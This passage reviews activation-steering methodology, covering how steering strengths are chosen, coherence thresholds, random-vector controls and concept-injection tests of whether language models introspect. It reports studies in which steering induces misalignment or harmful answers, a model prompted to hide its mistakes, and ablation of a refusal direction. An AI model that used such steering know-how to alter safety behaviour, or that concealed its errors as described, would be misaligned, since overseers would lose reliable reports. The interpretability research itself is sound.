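Researchers usually choose a strength by generating answers to prompts set aside for tuning, at a range of strengths. A second language model scores each answer for the target behaviour and, separately, for coherence. Among the strengths that pass a coherence threshold, the researchers then pick either the largest or the one that produces the most target behaviour.

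Without the separate coherence score, a broken model can look like a successfully steered one. In the sycophancy test by Kelkar and colleagues, the model chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. Unsteered Qwen agreed 84% of the time. A vector that just made the choice random would lower this to about 50%, which would look like a large reduction in sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a coherence threshold when they studied emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They steered GPT-4o with SAE features and measured strength as a multiple of the typical activation length at the SAE's layer. They first tested 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4, which in their experience usually changed behaviour without ruining the text. For the 40 features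 that caused the most misalignment, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, required an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100 when choosing a strength. They steered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters towards 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme or a formal tone. For each preference, they tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions per setting. Among the settings that met the coherence requirement, they chose the one with the highest style score and searched around it in steps of 0.1. The search ended early if the style score reached 90 with acceptable coherence.

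The two thresholds can give different results for the same answers. Four answers with a coherence of 94 and one with 0 average 75.2, which passes the second rule even though a fifth of the answers are unusable. Five answers with a coherence of 74 fail the second rule, but all five would count as coherent under the cutoff of 50 that Subbiah and colleagues describe as usual in earlier work.

| Study | Length of v | Setting chosen |
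|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Typical activation length | Highest strength with at most 10% of answers incoherent |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Difference between two averages | Most target behaviour with average coherence of at least 75 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Gap between good and bad answers along v | Most target behaviour with at least 90% of normal coherence |
| Kelkar and colleagues | 1 | Largest difference from random vectors of the same length |

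The last rule doesn't require the output to be coherent. For one of the vectors on Qwen, it selected a strength of 500, at which some runs collapsed into loops. Kelkar and colleagues left that result out of their main comparison.

None of the thresholds corresponds to a known boundary inside the model. A stricter threshold means a weaker intervention and usually less of the target behaviour, so success rates from studies with different thresholds aren't directly comparable.

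The tuning prompts also limit how much we can trust a chosen strength. With only five questions per setting, the setting that looks best may do so partly by chance. Some of the vectors that Subbiah and colleagues tuned still produced incoherent text or hardly any of the desired style, even on questions like those used for tuning. Many of the tuned vectors worked less well when they were applied to writing emails and summaries, although the tweet style became stronger in both models. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Subbiah and colleagues used a different judge and scale for the emails and summaries.

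### How quickly coherence can collapse

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, varied the steering strength α on Qwen3.5-27B, adding vectors at each of its first 16 layers. The model answered 313 harmful requests at each strength, and a judge model scored each answer's coherence out of 100. Answers scoring above 50 counted as coherent, so a clear refusal could pass. All 313 answers passed at α = 1, but only 63 passed at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. The average score fell from 94 to 26 and then to 4. In two examples of this collapse, the model produced little more than formatting markers.

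A researcher who counted only harmful answers would find almost none at α = 5 and might conclude that the model had become safe again. Leaving out the incoherent answers wouldn't help much, because only four answers would remain.

A control experiment on the same model and requests had a very different outcome at α = 3. Cao and colleagues added vectors from another source at four middle layers, and all 313 answers were coherent. The two experiments differed in the vectors, the layers and the number of layers, so they don't show which difference preserved coherence.

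### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for why stronger steering first helps and then does damage. They measure both effects with pairs of prepared answers to the same prompt. One answer, A₊, shows the target concept, and the other, A₋, shows its opposite. From the probabilities the model gives to them, they calculate

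preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Preference is high if A₊ is much more likely than A₋, and utility is high if the two answers together have much of the total probability. Suppose steering changes their probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4 because A₊ goes from 3 to 30 times as likely as A₋. Utility falls from −0.4 to −3.4 because the answers' combined probability drops from 40% to about 3%. The other 97% could go to gibberish or to other sensible answers, so utility is only an indirect measure of coherence.

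The explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that, for inputs the model handles well, activations nearly always lie in or near some low-dimensional region. The second is that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which describes how reliably the later layers can process it and never increases with distance from the region. Xu and colleagues assume that average validity D falls as steering gets stronger, and that this fall causes most of the damage. For positive α, they write it as

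D(α) = [1 + (α − α₊)² / L₊]^(−p₊)

Here α₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the natural region. L₊ sets how far the strength can move from α₊ before validity drops noticeably, and p₊ sets how steep the drop is. Negative strengths have their own three constants. Xu and colleagues chose this formula because it is smooth and falls off gradually; they didn't derive it from the shape of the region. If α₊ isn't zero, the formula also allows validity to rise at first, which doesn't quite fit the assumption that validity falls with strength. In some of their tests, utility did improve slightly under weak steering.

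They then predict that

preference = (aα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = k · D(α) + g

where a describes how well the steering vector lines up with the model's direction for the concept, and b, c, g and k are constants. The factor aα makes preference grow in a straight line while D is close to 1. Utility has no such factor because they assume that the steering vector has almost no component along the direction for utility.

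In a simple case, α₊ = 0, L₊ = 4, p₊ = 1 and a = 1, with b and c equal to zero. D is then 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.2 at α = 4. Preference is αD, which equals 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at these strengths. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 lowers both preference and utility. With p₊ = ½, preference would level off instead of falling, which is closer to the curves Xu and colleagues usually saw.

These formulas usually fit the results from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B closely on three datasets, both for steering vectors and for scaled changes to the model's weights. The R² was above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high R² is easier to reach here because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the measured curves are smooth.

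When they fitted the constants on training prompts and applied them to test prompts, which is a harder test, the utility formula still worked well for steering vectors, with an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The preference formula did less well for steering vectors. Its R² was between 0.65 and 0.80 on AxBench, a collection of concepts for testing steering, and −0.14 on one personality test, which is worse than predicting the average every time. For some weight changes the predictions failed badly, with an R² as low as −12.

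Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish the explanation, because Xu and colleagues never measured how far the activations were from the natural region. They inferred the loss of validity from the same preference and utility curves they used it to explain. They also fitted separate versions of D for preference and utility, although distance from a single region would suggest one shared version. Utility could fall for another reason, for example because later layers respond strongly to this direction even within the natural range. To test between these explanations, a researcher could measure the distance of the steered activations from a natural sample at each strength and check whether it predicts the drop in utility better than α does.

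A sweep finds the best strength for a given vector, but another vector may offer a much better compromise. The experiments support this conclusion, which doesn't depend on the geometry. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to increase preference while keeping both prepared answers likely. On AxBench with Gemma, these vectors scored 1.85 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.65 when the score also included fluency and following instructions. Vectors computed as plain differences of averages scored 1.16 and 1.06.

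### Why one strength doesn't suit every prompt

A sweep normally ends with one value of α for all prompts, chosen by its average effect, but prompts can need different strengths. Suppose each unit of α raises the logit difference between the desired answer and its alternative by 2. The desired answer then has the higher logit when α is above 0.5 for a prompt that starts at −1, and above 3 for one that starts at −6. If the generated text becomes incoherent at α = 2.5, no value works for the second prompt, and α = 2 is four times the minimum for the first.

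The effect per unit of strength also varies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier findings that a vector with a positive average effect can do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. A higher α can compensate for a weak effect but would probably worsen a reversed one. In his own tests on 36 behaviours, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector.

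The effect at a given strength varies, and so does the strength each case needs. In the language experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, choosing the strength separately for each token worked better than using the best fixed strength.

Herbster and colleagues tried to avoid changing tokens unnecessarily by first checking each token's position along the steering vector. Suppose dishonest answers average 0, honest ones average 10, and the boundary between them is at 5. Adding 10 to every token moves one at 0 to 10, but also moves one already at 8 to 18. Their first alternative moves tokens below 5 to a chosen target, such as 10, and leaves the rest alone. The second reflects tokens below 5 across the boundary, so a token at 4 moves to 6 and one at 0 moves to 10.

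Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to hide its mistakes, then tested the three methods on it. All three raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence of about 87 to 89. The fixed addition harmed the model's general abilities most. A target within the range of honest answers doesn't guarantee a natural activation, because it controls only one direction. The averages also come from whole answers, while individual tokens vary more widely.

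### Scaling SAE features beyond their usual values

With an SAE feature, the researcher can also check whether the feature ever reaches the steered value on ordinary text. Knowing the strength in units of activation length isn't enough to tell. The SAE that Wang and colleagues used rewrites each activation as a sum of 64 features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. If those 64 features were equally strong and their directions orthogonal, each would be an eighth as long as their sum, because √64 = 8. Adding a feature at 0.4 of the activation's length would then add about three times its usual contribution, and adding it at 0.75 would add six times. Real features differ greatly in strength, so the true multiple varies by feature.

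Steering also changes where the feature appears. With 64 of 2.1 million features active at each token, the average feature is active at about one token in 33,000. Wang and colleagues added the chosen feature at every token. A value that might be normal for a few words of an insult would hardly ever occur at every word of a question about car repairs.

Subtracting a feature can also create an unnatural state. Feature values in an SAE are normally zero or positive, so ordinary text doesn't take a feature below zero. If a feature's value at some token is 0.1 and the researcher subtracts 0.4, the activation ends up 0.3 past the point where the feature is absent. Setting the feature to zero would remove it without this overshoot.

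### Random directions of equal length

A steered model may change its behaviour simply because the added vector is large, whatever its direction. To test this, researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length at the same layer and positions. If the random vectors have little effect, the result depends on the direction of the steering vector as well as its length.

Kelkar and colleagues built vectors for three critical roles, such as a sceptic, without using examples of sycophancy, and compared them with ten random vectors. On Gemma, the role vectors reduced the sycophancy score by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random vector did (the standard deviation is taken across the random vectors). On Qwen, which is more sensitive to random vectors, the margin was only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. These figures imply that the average random vector reduced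 the score a third to nearly half as much as the role vectors did on Qwen, and a fifth to just over a quarter as much on Gemma. The Qwen result is therefore much weaker evidence that the roles themselves matter.

Ten random vectors also give a coarse comparison. If a steering vector were no different from the random ones, it would still have the largest effect of the eleven about 9% of the time. A researcher would need at least 19 random vectors to bring this down to 5%.

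A random vector is a fair control only if it has the same length as the steering vector. In a separate check on factual questions, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen a random vector at ten times the strength of the critical role vectors, a mismatch they acknowledge, and it produced repetitive non-answers. This shows that Qwen can't withstand a perturbation of that size, but not how it would respond to random vectors at the strength of the role vectors.

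Perturbations of the same length can also be unnatural to different degrees. Isotropic random vectors were an easy baseline to beat in Lee and Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiments, and a steering vector could likewise beat them without being specific to its concept. Steering vectors for unrelated concepts and differences between unrelated natural activations are stricter controls.

Beating the random vectors also doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's own direction for the behaviour. The critical-role vectors were nearly orthogonal to a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers, but on average they had 68% of its effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Vectors for two other roles, a scientist and a contrarian, reduced sycophancy on both models, but only when Kelkar and colleagues added them on Gemma and subtracted them on Qwen. Evidently, several different directions can change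 the same score. Any of them might work by activating a hidden pathway, and a direction that did so efficiently would easily pass the random-vector test.

### Why coherent text is weak evidence of a realistic state

A coherence threshold applies to the generated text, but later layers can produce coherent text even from an activation that is far from every natural one. They may cancel the deviation, as they do on an activation plateau, or the deviation may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the next token.

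Where the researcher steers also matters. In the control experiment where all 313 answers were coherent, Cao and colleagues steered the prompt and the next three generation steps. The model wrote the rest of each answer without further steering, although it could still read the altered activations at earlier positions. In such a case, the coherence of a long answer is a poor test of the few activations that the researcher changed directly.

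The scores can also miss damage in the text. Herbster and colleagues used a coherence judge that rated the fluency, structure and grammar of single answers. In conversations of 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion, they found that the fixed addition made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across turns. The methods that steered only some tokens caused much less repetition. A strength that passes a test on single answers may therefore be too high for a conversation.

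Herbster and colleagues also measured how likely the steered text was under the unsteered model. This can expose strange wording that a judge overlooks, but it can't show whether the activations that produced the text were natural, because the unsteered model computes its own activations when it processes the text. Checking that requires comparing the steered activations with natural ones directly. Some researchers use a diffusion model trained on natural activations to move steered activations back towards the natural range.

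A natural activation copied into the wrong context can make a model's answer incoherent, so incoherent text doesn't prove that an activation is unnatural. Strength is also hard to choose when researchers inject a concept and ask the model whether it notices, because too strong an injection can garble the reply so that it doesn't show whether the model noticed.

### From control to natural use

A vector that affects a behaviour clearly more than suitable controls do controls that behaviour under the tested conditions, whether or not the steered activations are realistic. To claim that the model normally uses the same direction, a researcher also needs evidence from runs without steering. Wang and colleagues found such evidence for a "toxic persona" feature. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, which by itself shows only control. But the feature was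 also more active, without any steering, in models that fine-tuning had misaligned, and subtracting it from those models reduced their misalignment.

This makes it more plausible that the model naturally uses the feature, but doesn't settle the question, because subtracting at every token can push the activation past the point where the feature is absent. A closer test would lower the feature only at the tokens where fine-tuning had raised it, and only by the amount it had risen. If misalignment still fell as much, an unnatural state would be a less likely explanation.

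## Injecting a concept and asking the model whether it notices

In concept injection, researchers add a steering vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The vector's strength determines both how much there is to notice and whether the model can still give a readable answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can introspect, that is, report accurately on their internal states without inferring them from their own text.

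### The original experiment

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, such as "dust", "bread" and "poetry". For "dust", for example, he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for the same request with 100 other words. His description suggests that he didn't rescale the vectors. If so, a strength of 1 adds the natural difference between a request about dust and an average request about a word. He mostly used a strength of 2, or twice that difference. He added the vector at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply, in a conversation that never mentions dust.

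The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Another Claude model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. Requiring the claim to come first excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer.

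Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released models claimed detection in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

Injections at strengths 2 and 4 succeeded most often, although the best strength varied by concept. The model typically reported nothing at lower strengths, while at higher strengths the concept dominated its reply. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and injecting "dust" made the model describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

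### Three explanations for a "yes"

The model may recognise the injected concept as foreign to the conversation. It may instead detect that its activations are abnormal, without any information about what is wrong, and then guess a word. Or the injection may simply push it towards answering "yes". These explanations make different predictions about what happens as the strength rises:

| Explanation | Claims of detection | Naming the concept | Other questions |
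|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Rise | Improves along with detection, and wrong guesses are close in meaning | Answers stay the same |
| Anomaly detection | Rise, even for directions with no clear meaning | Need not improve, and wrong guesses are unrelated | Answers stay the same |
| Bias towards "yes" | Rise | Need not improve | "Yes" becomes more common |

The naming column is the hardest to test, because a steered model tends to talk about the injected concept whether or not it has recognised it. Lindsey's success rate rises and then falls as injections get stronger, but this doesn't help distinguish the explanations. Under any of them, weak injections would have little effect and very strong ones would produce garbled replies, which count as failures.

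In most interventions, an abnormal activation is an unwanted side effect. When a model is asked whether it notices an injected concept, however, the abnormality may be what it detects. Making the injection more natural would then make it harder to notice.

Some of Lindsey's controls bear on these explanations. The model noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100, so length alone is not enough. But at strength 4, the negatives of the concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the concept vectors themselves. The words the model named in response to random and negative vectors followed no clear pattern. These results suggest that a vector needs the right kind of direction to be noticed, but not a recognisable meaning.

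### Noticing an injection without naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed detection in 53.9% of the replies counted and Llama in 31.7%. The rate of correctly naming the concept was at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama at any layer. Neither model claimed detection without an injection, although there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

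Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, more of their wrong guesses should have been related to those concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald also changed the experiment in two ways that affected naming and detection differently. In one version, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread". At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In another version, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct names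 also came later in the reply than wrong ones, at around the 43rd word rather than the 12th for one layer. Many of the correct names therefore seem to come from steering that continues after the model has claimed detection.

Whether the model detects an injection still depends on the direction. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up that Lindsey co-wrote. A linear prediction from the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in how often the model detected each one. Some injections are therefore easier to detect than others, even if detection is "content-agnostic" in the sense that the model has little information about what it has detected.

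Macar and colleagues also propose a circuit that would explain this. In layers soon after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond more strongly as the perturbation grows. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these all act on the same gates, so much of the information about which concept was injected could be lost there. They found that naming the concept relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

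### Counting only the coherent answers

Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies from their detection rates, reasoning that such replies provide no evidence about introspection. But strong injections cause many of these replies, so injection strength affects which trials are counted.

In a hypothetical example, an injection garbles 60 of 100 replies, and the model claims detection in 20 of the other 40. The detection rate is 50% among coherent replies and 20% across all trials. If a weaker injection had left all 100 replies coherent, with 20 claims of detection, then counting only coherent replies would make detection seem to rise from 20% to 50% as the strength increased, even though the number of detections stayed the same.

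The larger denominator doesn't solve the problem, because it counts every garbled reply as a failure to detect. If the 60 garbled replies had been readable, anywhere from none to all of them might have included a claim of detection, so the rate could have been anything from 20% to 80%. The coherent replies may also be atypical, coming mostly from trials where the injection had little effect or from short replies, which are easier to keep coherent. If a study gives both rates and the share of coherent replies at each strength, readers can at least see how much the filter matters.

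The problem could be severe in the open-model results. Lederman and Mahowald required only that at least 5% of replies be coherent at every layer, so up to 95% of the replies at some layers could be missing. They also kept only strengths at which the peak detection rate was at least 25%. For Llama, the two rules narrowed the range of strengths from 3–11 to 7–10. Selecting strengths by their detection rate makes sense for studying how detection works, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often detection occurs.

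For the same reason, Qwen's 53.9% doesn't show that it introspects better than Opus 4.1, which scored 20%. Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures and required the model to name the correct concept. The closest figure for Qwen, 13.9% for correct naming, still excludes incoherent replies.

### Testing for a bias towards "yes"

Lindsey tested whether injection biases the model toward answering "yes" in general by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". "Yes" did not become more common, and at high strengths the answers became too incoherent to count as either. He also tested whether the model might claim detection as an excuse to talk about the concept, by inviting it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

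Unrelated questions can miss a bias toward "yes" that appears only when the question resembles the original one. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. When they asked more absurd questions with an injection of strength 6 at layer 30, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered "yes" more often to the original question at that layer. Bias may therefore explain the whole effect at some layers but only part of it at others.

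Macar and colleagues found a clear bias toward claiming detection in the base version of Gemma3-27B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. It claimed detection in about 40% of trials with an injection at strengths up to 4, but also in 42.3% of trials without one, so the 40% rate is not evidence that it noticed the injections.

They then tested whether bias along a single direction could explain the assistant version's results. For two concepts A and B, they injected the difference A − B and its opposite, B − A. If a vector worked only by pushing the activation along a "yes" direction, its opposite would push towards "no", so at most one should produce a claim of detection. But both did for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts. This rules out bias along a single direction as the full explanation, but not a bias that depends on how far the activation moves, whichever way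 it moves.

A model's "no" can also be misleading. Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma, on the theory that assistant training teaches models to deny having internal states. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They used this strength because the altered model lost coherence at higher strengths. The original model could apparently detect many injections that it denied, so its threshold for reporting an injection may be well above its threshold for detecting one.

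### Removing the injection before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into layers 21–42 of the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the injection could influence the model only through attention to the stored results from the earlier tokens. They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token was "yes".

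This avoids the problem with coherence, since the model writes nothing during the injection and every trial gives a probability. It also prevents the model from using its own strange text to work out the answer.

When the prompt only described the experiment, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. These figures are probabilities averaged over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector, not shares of written replies.

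Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability by an average of 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for the concepts. Injections hardly changed the model's answers to questions with obvious answers. But they shifted its answers by up to 25.8 points on some questions that it often gets wrong, and with several prompts these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections shifting answers the model is unsure about.

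The document didn't help every model. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% (chance is 50%), largely because it biased the model toward answering "yes", which the model now did in 97% of cases without an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, using a numbered list in random order. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. In Qwen-32B, choices measured near the end of the network gave 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. Much of this information came from a few concepts. With the document, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it also chose it 43% of the time on average across all nine concepts. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

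A signal with no information about the injected concept could not have produced these results. But they don't establish that the model recognized the injection, because the concept may remain in the stored activations and influence the model's choice without the model detecting it as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald raised this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. The experiments also used only one injection strength for each model, so they don't show whether detection and identification improve together as the injection gets stronger.

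### Telling an injection from an unusual prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the original design can't distinguish detecting an injection from detecting anything unusual, because only the injected trials are unusual. They added trials with unchanged activations but a prompt that began with lines such as "You are obsessed with" a concept. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it answered "injection" in 10.9% of the injected trials and 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt. It gave no false positives on ordinary trials.

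They also let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers with one version of the question:

| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the model labeled the injected trials as injections and as prompt manipulations almost equally often. The table does contain weak evidence that the model distinguished the two. Among trials where it reported either kind of interference, it reported an injection in 52% of those with an injection and 38% of those with a manipulated prompt. But detection rates varied widely between concepts, and the rows differ mostly in how often the model reported any interference.

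The injection site may have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which each model detected injections most accurately, and the chosen layer in their main tests on Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2. An injection so close to the input may resemble a change to the text more than an injection two-thirds of the way through the network would. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt also changes the model's internal states, so a model might have access to those states and still be wrong about what changed them.

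Text that is merely odd doesn't always cause a false report. When Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's opening reply from "Ok" to "Bread", neither of their models falsely reported an injection. The obsessive prompt is a much stronger manipulation, and the two studies used different models, so the results don't conflict.

Even a model that passed the three-way test might not be monitoring its own states. Singh and colleagues point out that it could simply report an injection whenever an activation's norm exceeds some threshold. Its detection rate would then rise with injection strength, as it would if the model recognised the concept. The weak response to random vectors of equal length counts against the simplest version of this rule. To test for such a rule directly, Singh and colleagues suggest using cases with a high norm but no intervention, and cases with an intervention but no high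 norm. Rotating an activation towards a concept without changing its length would provide the second kind.

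## How an unrealistic state can give the expected answer for the wrong reason

Grant and colleagues call an off-distribution change harmless if it leaves the researcher's claim about the model intact, and pernicious if it can undermine that claim. A pernicious change typically activates a hidden pathway, which may be a single neuron, a direction or a whole subcircuit. Even then, the model may still give the answer the researcher predicted.

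### Changes that later computation ignores

The simplest harmless changes are those that the next weight matrix cancels, known as its null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ, which can include all the remaining layers. Over a set X of activations, the behavioural null space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

A change in this set has no effect on the result of ψ.

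Suppose ψ depends on a coordinate b only through its sign, and b is usually large when another coordinate, a, is large. One input gives (a, b) = (10, 8) and another gives (1, 1). Patching b from (1, 1) into (10, 8) produces (10, 1), a combination that may never occur naturally. But b is still positive, so the result of ψ doesn't change. The divergence therefore doesn't undermine a claim about which coordinates control the result.

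The same change could mislead a researcher studying the layers inside ψ, because those layers may process (10, 1) and (10, 8) differently before reaching the same result. Activation plateaus raise a similar problem, since a deviation that doesn't affect the answer could still distort a claim about the layers that remove it. A researcher may also perturb the null space on purpose to check that the model ignores it. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can apply to every claim.

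### A patch that works through a silent neuron

Grant and colleagues demonstrate a hidden pathway in a network small enough to calculate by hand. It takes an activation with four coordinates, h₁ to h₄, and passes it through three ReLU neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Only four activations occur naturally, two for each class.

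The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the difference is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Coordinates | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
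| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds in both cases. It changes B2 to class A through u₁, the neuron that also identifies A1, but it changes B1 to class A only through u₃, which is inactive on all four natural activations. This difference can't be detected from the score, because B1 + δ has the same score as A2.

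The size of the change doesn't reveal the problem either, because both patches have a length of 0.87. Both patched activations are also 0.5 from the class-A average and 0.87 from the nearest natural activation. The only obvious warning is that the fourth coordinate of B1 + δ is −0.5, while on natural inputs it is always 0 or 1.

### Changing the strength of the patch

Grant and colleagues calculate the result only at full strength, but the same weights determine what happens when the patch is αδ. For B1, the neurons become

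u₁ = ReLU(0.25α − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(0.5α − 0.5), u₃ = ReLU(1.5α − 1)

The hidden neuron u₃ switches on above α = 2/3, while u₂ switches on only above 1 and u₁ only above 2. Between 2/3 and 1, the flip therefore depends entirely on u₃. Above 1, u₂ would be enough to flip B1 without u₃, but u₃ still contributes most of the score.

For B2, they become

u₁ = 0.25α, u₂ = ReLU(0.5α − 0.5), u₃ = ReLU(1.5α − 2)

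Here the natural neuron u₁ responds to any positive strength, while the hidden neuron responds only to strengths above 4/3. At α = 2, u₃ accounts for half of the score for B2 and 80% of the score for B1.

Choosing the strength by its success rate would lead a researcher towards the hidden pathway. Up to α = 2/3, the patch flips only B2, through a natural neuron. Above 2/3 it flips both cases, but the hidden neuron is always active for B1, so no strength flips both through natural neurons alone.

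### Why an average need not be a natural state

To check where the effect came from, Grant and colleagues project the patched activation onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2, and B1 + δ projects onto its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At the midpoint, u₃ is inactive and the score is zero. They take this to confirm that the flip came from the divergence.

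But the midpoint is the class-A average, and the network doesn't classify it as A. Every other point on the segment has a positive score, while the midpoint leaves both u₁ and u₂ exactly at their thresholds. B2 + δ projects onto the same midpoint and also loses its flip, even though it used only a natural neuron. The loss of the effect therefore doesn't show that the patch relied on a hidden pathway. The example also shows that projecting onto an average or a convex hull doesn't guarantee a natural state.

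Grant and colleagues also propose an algorithm for classifying divergences as harmless or harmful. It fits a flat surface to the nearest natural activations of the intended class, projects the patched activation onto it, and takes the difference between the patched activation and its projection as the divergence. It then adds this vector to a range of natural activations and classifies the divergence as harmless if the result of ψ never changes by more than a small tolerance.

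In the example, the leftover vector is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for B1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for B2. If ψ is the exact score, adding either vector to the four natural activations changes at least one score, so the algorithm classifies both vectors as harmful. If ψ is only the predicted class, the vector from B1 counts as harmless because it never changes the class, while the vector from B2 counts as harmful because adding it to B2 changes the class to A. The algorithm would then classify the patch that used the hidden neuron as harmless and the one that didn't as harmful. Grant and colleagues present the algorithm as an approximation that applies only when the behavioural null space contains exactly the harmless changes.

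### Dormant behavioural changes

A hidden pathway can also have side effects that appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues call a change dormant if it affects behaviour in some contexts but not in others. Testing only in contexts where behaviour stays the same would make the intervention look safe.

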